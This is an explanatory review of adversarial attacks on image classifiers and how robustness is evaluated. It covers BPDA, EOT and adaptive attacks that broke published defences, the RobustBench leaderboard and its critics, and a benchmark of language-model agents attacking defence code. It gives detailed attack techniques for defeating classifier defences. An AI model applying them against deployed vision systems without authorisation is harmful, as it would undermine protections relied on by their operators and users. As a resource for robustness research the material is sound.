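Attacking a randomised classifier takes more computation because each step uses several gradient samples. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) evaluated an image classifier whose internal state starts at random. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models with 20 gradient samples per step, so 100 steps of APGD take 2,000 gradients. They also ran PGD with five restarts, up to 100 steps and 5 samples per step, which takes up to 2,500 gradients per image, and added Square Attack and transferred examples as checks. Their headline figure on CIFAR-10 was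 76.63%, and they warn against comparing it directly with scores from standard AutoAttack, because the two versions run different sets of attacks.

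## Why attacks fail and robustness is overstated

Reported robust accuracy is too high whenever an attack misses adversarial examples that exist. Often the attack misses them because the gradient gives no useful search direction. In other cases the gradient is useful, but the loss rewards the wrong outcome or the evaluator stops the attack too early.

Gradient masking can arise by accident, as when a network trained on FGSM examples learns to make one-step attacks fail. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They trace obfuscated gradients to operations without a usable derivative, randomness, and very long chains of computation.

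### Operations without a usable derivative

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so does one at 0.53. The derivative of the rounding step is therefore zero, and PGD does not move. But the attacker can still influence the classifier by raising the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, gets around this. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome operation with a similar function that has a derivative. If the operation g changes the image only slightly, the replacement can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then uses the approximation

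∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

where f is the classifier behind g. In the rounding example, suppose the loss rises with the pixel's value and the step size is 0.02. The first step takes the pixel from 0.52 to 0.54 and changes nothing, but the second takes it to 0.56, and the classifier then sees 0.6. Because individual steps can be wasted or slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

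The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and did not work against another.

The thermometer encoding defence replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros showing how many thresholds the pixel exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, replacing entry k on the backward pass with min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), which is zero below the threshold and rises with the pixel value above it. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

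The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against their weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

Careless arithmetic can also make gradients unreliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined an ensemble whose code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in turn, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacking with the margin loss reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong label in turn, from five random starts, reduced it to below 5%.

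### Randomness

Some defences alter the image or the network at random each time they run. A gradient computed on one run fits that run's random draw and may not help on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average output instead:

∇ₓ E[ f_r(x) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) × ( ∇ₓ f_r₁(x) + … + ∇ₓ f_rₙ(x) )

Here r is the random draw, E is the average over draws, and r₁ to rₙ are independent samples. Averaging n gradients divides the noise by the square root of n, so averaging 25 reduces it by a factor of five. The attacker needs to know how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which numbers it will draw.

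Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random, and its designers tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero by averaging ten gradients at each of many steps. Another defence randomly resizes and pads the image. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and they called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten runs.

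Averaging helps an attacker only if it happens during the search for a perturbation. Mixup Inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs. Its designers ran PGD several times on each image and averaged the resulting perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. Each run was ineffective, so the average was not much better. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the blending and averaging at every step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The defence had added almost nothing, since the same network scored 42.5% without it.

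EOT doesn't correct a bad objective. One detector rejects inputs whose logits shift too much when it adds noise, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. They had tried PGD with EOT, but PGD produces images on which the network is abnormally confident, which the detector also detects. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image of another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced that image's logits. In the detector's basic setting, this attack evaded detection 83% of the time, and adding EOT to this objective raised the rate to 100%.

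### Long computations and optimisation at test time

Purification often runs many rounds of computation on every image. Differentiating through all of them is like differentiating through a very deep network, because the gradient is a product of many factors. A product of fifty factors is about 10⁻¹⁵ if each factor is 0.5 and about 10¹⁵ if each is 2, and a gradient that small or that large is not much use to an attack.

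PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace the input with a more probable image nearby. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the gradients instead of computing them through the generative model, and accuracy fell to 9%. They also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network.

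Another remedy is reparameterisation, which changes the variable the attacker searches over. Suppose the purifier g projects every image onto the set of images a generator can produce. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images from that set. A perfect purifier leaves such images unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z), and the attacker can differentiate f(h(z)) without going through g.

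Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with a close match from a generative network. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, so Defense-GAN would offer no protection if its search for a match were perfect. But the actual search is imperfect, and it altered the adversarial images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

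It isn't clear how much of the remaining 55% is robustness. Errors in the purifier's search are part of the system, and they could in principle remove some adversarial examples. They could also make the examples harder to find, which would not count as robustness. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence does not become more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The 55% is an upper bound on robustness from an attack with a known weakness, so it is poor evidence for the defence.

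### Nine defences from one conference

At ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues tested all nine and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially. The table gives the accuracy that remained, without added adversarial training. The ℓ∞ budget for the CIFAR-10 defences was 0.031, except in the last row, where it was 0.015.

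| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from an input's distance to its neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
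| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated match | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce the robustness of either below what its designers had claimed. Because Athalye and colleagues covered every eligible paper, seven out of nine is a fair measure of how common the problem was at that conference. One of the seven papers, on local intrinsic dimensionality, proposed a way to detect adversarial examples rather than a defence as such.

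### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is finished, with full knowledge of how it works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that tried one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 defences from recent leading conferences and showed that every one was substantially less robust than claimed, even though almost all had already faced some kind of adaptive attack.

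They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all 13 doesn't show that every published defence would fail. They did not try to reduce accuracy to zero, though most of the defences turned out to be no better than an undefended network. Before publishing, they contacted the designers of every defence, and all but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

The new attacks used known techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The table gives five results on CIFAR-10, where "before" is the accuracy in the original paper or under a standard attack.

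| Defence | Before | After | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Average the gradient over nearby points |
| New training loss | 24% | Under 0.5% | Use the defence's own distance measure as the loss |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Remove unstable operations and change the loss |
| Diverse ensemble (ε = 0.01) | 48% | 0% | Run longer, then add a different kind of attack |
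| Mixup Inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Take the gradient through the blending step |

Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss of a k-winners-take-all network stayed almost flat until a tiny change in the image activated a different set of neurons, and then jumped. A gradient describes the loss only up to the nearest jump, so they averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This required two million gradients per image, far more than a standard evaluation uses. The accuracies that Croce and Hein measured on a defence of this kind were probably still much too high, even with their longer run of Square Attack.

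The defence with a new training loss was tested using an unsuitable attack loss. The network turns an image into a feature vector and picks the class whose fixed centre is nearest. Its designers treated the negative distances to the centres as logits and attacked with cross-entropy. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, so the gradients were very weak. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

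The diverse ensemble had no masked gradients at all. Its designers had run only ten iterations with small steps, and Tramèr and colleagues reported what happened as they improved the attack:

- Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%.
- Raising the number of iterations to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 iterations cut it to 10%.
- Three runs per image cut it to 7%.
- An attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original cut it to 5%, and repeating that attack cut it to 0%.

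The original paper listed several attacks, but three were close variants of PGD. If one fails to converge, the others probably will too.

Complicated defences often depend on one component. One classifier combined three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms varied much between classes, and an ordinary PGD attack on that term reduced accuracy to below 5%. The classifier also got 5% to 10% of unaltered images wrong by chance on any given run, so an attacker could defeat it by submitting the same image repeatedly.

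In some cases, an attack could maximize the loss exactly and still miss an adversarial example, as on Robey and colleagues' three-label classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they recommend checking for this before tuning anything else. But an inconsistent loss sometimes works. They attacked a majority vote of three networks by averaging the networks' probabilities, although two votes are enough to win, and accuracy still fell to 1.5%.

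### Checks that expose a weak attack

A stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, so if it does worse, the attack is not working well. Carlini and colleagues built much of their evaluation checklist on comparisons of this kind, and Athalye and colleagues had earlier listed five symptoms of obfuscated gradients. The last row below comes from Tramèr and colleagues.

| What should happen | What it indicates if it doesn't |
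|---|---|
| PGD breaks more images than FGSM | PGD is stuck at a poor local maximum, or its step size is wrong |
| A larger ε breaks more images | The search is flawed, because a larger ε still allows every smaller change |
| Accuracy falls to random guessing at a very large ε | Someone has applied the attack incorrectly, or the gradients are masked |
| White-box attacks beat gradient-free and transferred attacks | The defence is probably masking its gradients |
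| Random noise breaks no image that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack has room to improve |
| Doubling the iterations changes nothing | The attack had not converged |
| Attacks succeed once the evaluator fixes a defence's random numbers | Something other than randomness is blocking the attack |
| An adaptive attack clearly beats one that ignores the defence | The attacker has not adapted it properly |

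Several of the broken defences had shown these symptoms in their original papers. Examples transferred from an adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer-encoded model's accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. The error-correcting ensemble's designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, and they took the fall in accuracy with growing ε as evidence against gradient masking. But an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same solid grey, which makes the ten classes impossible to tell apart, so their attack must have been failing.

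In Croce and Hein's results, the gradient-free Square Attack beat every gradient attack on the k-winners-take-all network, which is another sign that the gradient attacks were failing. Carlini and colleagues advise examining the individual images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeded to find out why the gradient attack failed on them.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, because an attacker can choose the better attack for each image. If two attacks each break 30 of 100 correctly classified images, with no overlap, either attack alone leaves 70 images correctly classified, but the two together leave 40.

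Failing a check is strong evidence that an attack is weak, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is strong. For example, gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against randomised networks, so they may not beat a gradient attack even when it is failing too. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report that researchers have still often used the five symptoms as a conclusive test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and argued that the symptoms don't cover every case of obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues had said much the same when they first published the list.

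### Dummy classes: an attack with the wrong goal

Standard attacks can also fail on a defence whose gradients work. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence called DUCAT, which adds a "dummy" class to the network for each real class. Training steers ordinary images of a cat towards "cat" and adversarial ones towards "dummy cat". At test time, the system treats either answer as "cat".

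One DUCAT model kept 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, nearly 15 points more than the model of Mądry and colleagues.

Standard attacks are designed to raise some other logit above the logit of the correct class. In a DUCAT network, the easiest one to raise is usually the matching dummy, because training encourages this. For example, an attack on a network with three real classes might produce the logits (4, 1, 3) for the real classes and (6, 0, 0) for their dummies, where the first class is correct. The usual margin is 4 − 6 = −2, which looks like a successful attack. But the largest output is the first dummy, so the system still gives the correct answer.

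To fool the system, an attack has to make this quantity negative:

max( z_y, z_{y+K} ) − max over all other i of zᵢ

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_{y+K} is the logit of its dummy. In the example, the expression equals max(4, 6) − 3 = 3, so the attack is still far from succeeding.

Lowering this quantity directly has a drawback, because its gradient acts on only the larger of the two protected logits. The attack could push one down while the other rises. DAWA therefore works on both at once and maximises

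α · CE(z/s, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z/s, y + K)

where CE is cross-entropy and s is the gap between the two largest logits. Dividing by s stops very large or small logits from distorting the gradient, much as the denominator does in the DLR loss. The weight α depends on which protected logit is ahead:

α = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −c (z_y − z_{y+K}) ) )

If the two are equal, α is 0.5. In the example the dummy leads by 2, so with c = 2, α is about 0.02 and the attack focuses almost entirely on lowering the dummy. Yu and colleagues found that a moderate c worked better than a very large c, which makes α switch abruptly between 0 and 1.

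The table gives percentage accuracies at ε = 8/255 for DUCAT combined with three kinds of adversarial training, the standard method and two variants of it, MART and Consistency-AT. The last column gives accuracy against a version of DAWA that also tries specific wrong labels and runs for 1,000 steps.

| Training used with DUCAT | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
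|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 88.81 | 62.71 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.65 | 57.81 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| Consistency-AT, CIFAR-10 | 89.51 | 63.80 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| Standard, CIFAR-100 | 70.71 | 29.56 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 56.73 | 34.32 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| Consistency-AT, CIFAR-100 | 72.29 | 30.73 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

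On the first model, DAWA lowered accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in its full run. This suggests that the gradients were informative and that the standard attacks used them to search in the wrong place.

The first model's accuracy under DAWA is 29.52%, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in more than the dummy classes, but nothing here suggests that the dummies add robustness. The first model is slightly more accurate on unchanged images, at 88.81% against 87.14%, so the method may give up robustness for a little ordinary accuracy. DAWA's figures are upper bounds on robustness, and a later attack may lower them again.

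AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a designer can know in advance what a defence will face, and Yu and colleagues argue that DUCAT exploits this. The 29-point gap on the first model shows how much an attack designed for the defence can add.

### Can language-model agents break defences?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark tests whether agents built on large language models can do that analysis. In its published version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best ensemble of agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises and 37% of defences in real research code.

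An earlier version, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes how they built the benchmark. They used automatic filters to narrow 612,495 papers to 1,652 that might propose a defence, then selected by hand 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 cleaner ones from a Google self-study course on evaluating robustness.

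The benchmark gives an agent a defence's code, a working way to run it, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and may also provide the defence's paper. The agent must return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This makes success easy to verify, and a good result would also be useful research.

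The earlier version also records the stage at which agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in that version, ran 31 of the 51 real defences on an image, made 22 differentiable, took one FGSM step on 13 and extended that to PGD on 11. Many failures had more to do with old software than with attack design. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. But when the code worked and the gradients were obfuscated, no agent correctly identified a fix.

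Agents' success on teaching exercises with tidy code did not reliably predict their success on the code of real defences. In the published version, Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but they broke only 13% and 30% of the real defences, respectively. The agents may have seen published attacks on some of these defences during training, but this probably made little difference, because giving them the attack paper did not significantly raise their success rate.

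Even a perfect attacker might not break every defence, because some may be partly robust. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps slightly more than half of its ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack, so that standard attack would not count as breaking it. The 37% is therefore a share of all the real defences in the benchmark, not just those an expert could break. It also comes from models available in 2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer agents can do.

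## RobustBench: its rules, its ranking and its critics

An adaptive attack takes time to design and fits only one defence, so researchers cannot rank dozens of models with adaptive attacks alone. Croce and colleagues instead use AutoAttack for RobustBench, the public leaderboard they launched in 2020. They test all models for a given dataset at the same perturbation budget, and admit only the kinds of model on which they expect AutoAttack to be reliable.

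### How a model gets its score

RobustBench covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet, so an attacker can shift each colour value by up to 8 or 4 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 and applies only to the CIFAR datasets. Separate leaderboards for common corruptions, such as fog and blur, involve no attacker and report average accuracy across corruption types and severities.

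Anyone who wants a model listed must have a public paper describing it and give the organisers the trained weights, which can stay private. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They sometimes list a model temporarily based on its designers' AutoAttack run, but they mark the result as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the weights.

Each entry shows accuracy on unchanged images, accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Outside researchers can submit stronger attacks, and the lowest accuracy determines the rank. Some corrections are tiny. For example, one 2021 model's accuracy fell from 66.58% to 66.56%, or by two images in 10,000, because its designers had also run an attack that tries several target labels.

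The defence MeanSparse needed a larger correction. It adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. In April 2026, RobustBench listed the top CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse added at 75.28% under AutoAttack, 1.57 points above the same network without it. But APGD combined with BPDA had lowered the figure to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%. In the model tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, the other five MeanSparse entries under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks also score below a plain network of the same architecture. This suggests that the operation made adversarial examples harder for AutoAttack to find without making the networks more robust.

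AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. Croce and colleagues added this rule after studying the k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. The warning appears only if Square Attack succeeds, so it cannot flag a defence on which all four attacks fail.

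### What the entry rules leave out

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model. In their view, such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

| Excluded models | Reason | What goes unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose gradients are zero for most inputs | Gradient attacks get no direction, gradient-free attacks are weaker, and BPDA needs fitting to each defence | Defences that round pixel values or encode them in discrete steps |
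| Models with random behaviour | Gradients are noisy, averaging them is not always enough, and the label can change between runs | Random resizing, injected noise, and randomised classifiers that come with certificates |
| Models that run an optimisation loop to classify an image | Differentiating through the loop is difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually need hand-made losses | Purifiers that search for a clean version of the image, and models that adapt to each test input |

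Earlier defences support this caution. Thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning, random resizing and Defense-GAN would all have broken at least one of these rules, and all four proved much weaker than their designers claimed. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

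A high place on the RobustBench leaderboard means only that a model is among the best of those that qualify. The classifier that Habibi and colleagues evaluated, for example, is ineligible because its internal state is randomly initialized.

The rules can also let a misleading defence through. DUCAT breaks none of them, but AutoAttack greatly overstated its robustness.

### The CIFAR-10 record, from 44% to 74%

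The best score on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks has risen by almost 30 points since the model of Mądry and colleagues. The table lists that model and five later ones that led or nearly led the field. Carmon, Gowal and Rebuffi, each with colleagues, added real photographs from outside CIFAR-10 to the training set, while Wang and colleagues added images from a generative model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented the current leader in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). All six are WideResNets, a family of image networks whose names include one number for the number of layers and another for their width.

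| Designers | Published | Network | Added training images | Accuracy, unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
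| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | Synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | Synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

More data accounts for much of the rise. Gowal and colleagues' network reached only 57.14% when trained without the added photographs. Network size mattered less in their tests, since a smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained with them scored 62.76%.

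The leaderboard has a column for extra data, but it doesn't count synthetic images as extra. The top model is therefore listed as using none, although Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues trained their model on only the original training set, so comparing the two models gives only weak evidence of which training method is better.

AutoAttack also showed that some defences had only appeared to work. In the 2020 edition of the leaderboard, published in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the bottom four defences have almost no robustness. Manifold regularisation scored 1.35%, a method that restricts the network's hidden representations 0.28%, Jacobian regularisation 0.26%, and a clustering method called ClusTR 0.00%, the same as an ordinary network with no defence. Two of the four papers had appeared at the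 major conferences ICCV and ICLR.

The record on the leaderboard has not changed since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 and that of Wang and colleagues first on CIFAR-100, with a score of 42.66%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, the newest from 2024. We cannot tell from the leaderboard alone whether progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting models.

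### ImageNet and the size of the differences

On ImageNet, the highest score in the model tables of Croce and colleagues is 59.68%, from a large Swin transformer trained with a method called MIMIR. An earlier Swin transformer of the same size is second with 59.56%. The evaluation uses 5,000 images, so the two models differ by six images, and their order could easily reverse on another sample. The best model from 2020 in the same tables scores 38.14%, so the gains over several years are much larger.

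*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) independently checks the leaderboard's scores using 1,000 ImageNet images. Eleven of the models it tested with AutoAttack scored between 0.5 and 2.0 points higher than on the leaderboard. The order stayed nearly the same, although some models with close scores changed places. The choice of images can therefore change a model's score by more than the gap between many neighbouring entries.

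The same test shows why it matters to evaluate every model with the same attack. Across the eleven models, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Because the gap varied, one WideResNet ranked above a small transformer called XCiT-S12 under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but below it under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

### Would more computing power solve CIFAR-10?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data could close the remaining gap. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Seven generator settings produced images of different quality, which the team measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match.

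They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from these choices. For perfect synthetic images, the main one reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow. The last, E, is the loss that no amount of growth removes. Poorer images raise this floor, from 0.48 for perfect images to 0.56 for those from one of the better generators.

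The formula worked well within the range tested, and it predicted losses for two generator settings left out of the fit. It also implied that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their computing budget. With the same budget, a network with 79 million parameters scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for their 267-million-parameter network. Spending more computation on a larger network then produced the record of 73.71%.

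The fitted floor on loss, converted to accuracy, implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The 90% ceiling is much less certain than the predictions they tested. It comes from extending the fitted curve to hundreds of millions of times more computation than any of their runs used, assuming the same kind of network and training. A better architecture or training method could follow a different curve, so the estimate is poor evidence of a limit for every classifier, though it is good evidence that scaling up this method is impractical.

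### When the attack changes what people see

RobustBench scores models on the assumption that no allowed change alters an image's true label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Based on its accuracy on unchanged images, the model misclassified 632 of these even without an attack.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. The three people also rated their confidence as high or low, then labelled the original versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images, and GPT-4 labelled only 44.12% of the attacked images correctly.

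The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In some, including one of a horse, people could no longer recognise the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the model agreed on the same wrong label. Attacks on very robust networks seem especially likely to produce invalid images, because such networks change their answer only when the image starts to resemble another class.

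If people could correctly label all the other attacked images, which the model had classified correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues take the closeness of this figure to the predicted ceiling as support for the prediction, but it could be a coincidence. The human figure includes errors that the attack did not cause, because the published averages imply that the three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images. It also does not measure human robustness, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the people. Three raters from the research team are too few for a precise estimate.

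Removing the 727 images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human average to 96.46%. The model still fails on 1,902 images that passed the validity test, so invalid images account for only about 28% of its errors. The corrected score is somewhat generous because the raters examined only images the model had got wrong, so removing some of them could only raise its score. Attacks on another model would produce different invalid images, so it is hard to create one cleaned test set for all models.

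### Are AutoAttack's images too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack changes images so heavily that a simple detector would catch nearly all the altered images. They also argue that results on small images don't carry over to larger ones.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into patterns of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, learns from these strengths to separate attacked images from clean ones. One version uses only the image, and another uses the network's internal responses to it. Lorenz and colleagues calculate an attack's success rate under detection by multiplying its success rate against the network by the share of attacked images that the detector misses. On CIFAR-10,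 the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the network every time and the image-only detector missed 42.67% of the attacked images, so the attack's success rate under detection was also 42.67%.

The table gives these rates, in percent, for the image-only detector with a random forest. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that moves an image just across a nearby decision boundary.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | ImageNet, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 pixels | ImageNet, 128 pixels |
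|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00 | 11.67 | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | 0.00 | 11.00 | 4.33 | 0.67 |
| DeepFool | 53.33 | 53.00 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.67 | 48.33 | 46.00 | 41.33 |

The detector learned almost nothing about DeepFool, since it did about as well as random guessing, which would miss about half the attacked images. It did very well against AutoAttack, and even better on larger images. The effect of image size is less clear for photographs of faces, because two tables in the paper give different results for AutoAttack, 0% and 23%, with the same detector, budget and 128-pixel size.

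Much of the contrast arises because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, while APGD can use the whole budget. AutoAttack includes a minimum-norm attack, but it is rarely used on an undefended network because APGD breaks almost every image first. A fixed ℓ∞ budget also allows a larger total change in a larger image. Shifting every colour value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 in a 32×32 image and 7.0 in a 128×128 image.

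Reducing the budget makes AutoAttack much harder to detect from the image alone. On 128-pixel ImageNet images, its success rate under detection rose from 0.67% at 8/255 to 17% at 4/255, RobustBench's ImageNet budget, and to 41% at 2/255. The detector that uses the network's internal responses kept the rate at 1% even at 2/255, so the objection does not depend entirely on an oversized budget.

The near-perfect detection depends on an attacker who ignores the detector. A detector is part of the defence, so a white-box attacker would know about it and try to fool both the detector and the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues did not test this. Earlier detectors have done badly against attackers who adapted to them, including a noise-based one that Tramèr and colleagues evaded every time. The Fourier detector might do better, but detecting an attack that was not designed to evade it is weak evidence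 that it would.

The measure also doesn't count false alarms. If the detector's test set held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the published scores imply that in tests with AutoAttack it rejected about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and about a third of clean 32-pixel ImageNet images, a rate few users would accept.

The experiments also used only undefended networks, which tiny changes can fool, whereas RobustBench ranks networks trained to resist such changes. A minimum-norm attack would need larger changes to fool those networks, and the detector might detect them. The results therefore don't show that RobustBench ranks robust models incorrectly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the criticism and uses FGSM and PGD as its main test, but reaches mostly the same conclusions about training methods and architectures with AutoAttack. That agreement supports the comparisons between models,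 but it doesn't resolve the criticism about detection, because Lorenz and colleagues found FGSM and PGD about as easy to detect as AutoAttack.

Croce and colleagues call small-norm robustness necessary but not sufficient, which answers only part of the objection. They never claimed that a good score makes a model safe in use. But if a detector did withstand adaptive attacks, a system could be secure even though its classifier scored badly on RobustBench. Small-norm robustness is therefore necessary for a classifier that works alone, but may not be for a larger system with other protection.

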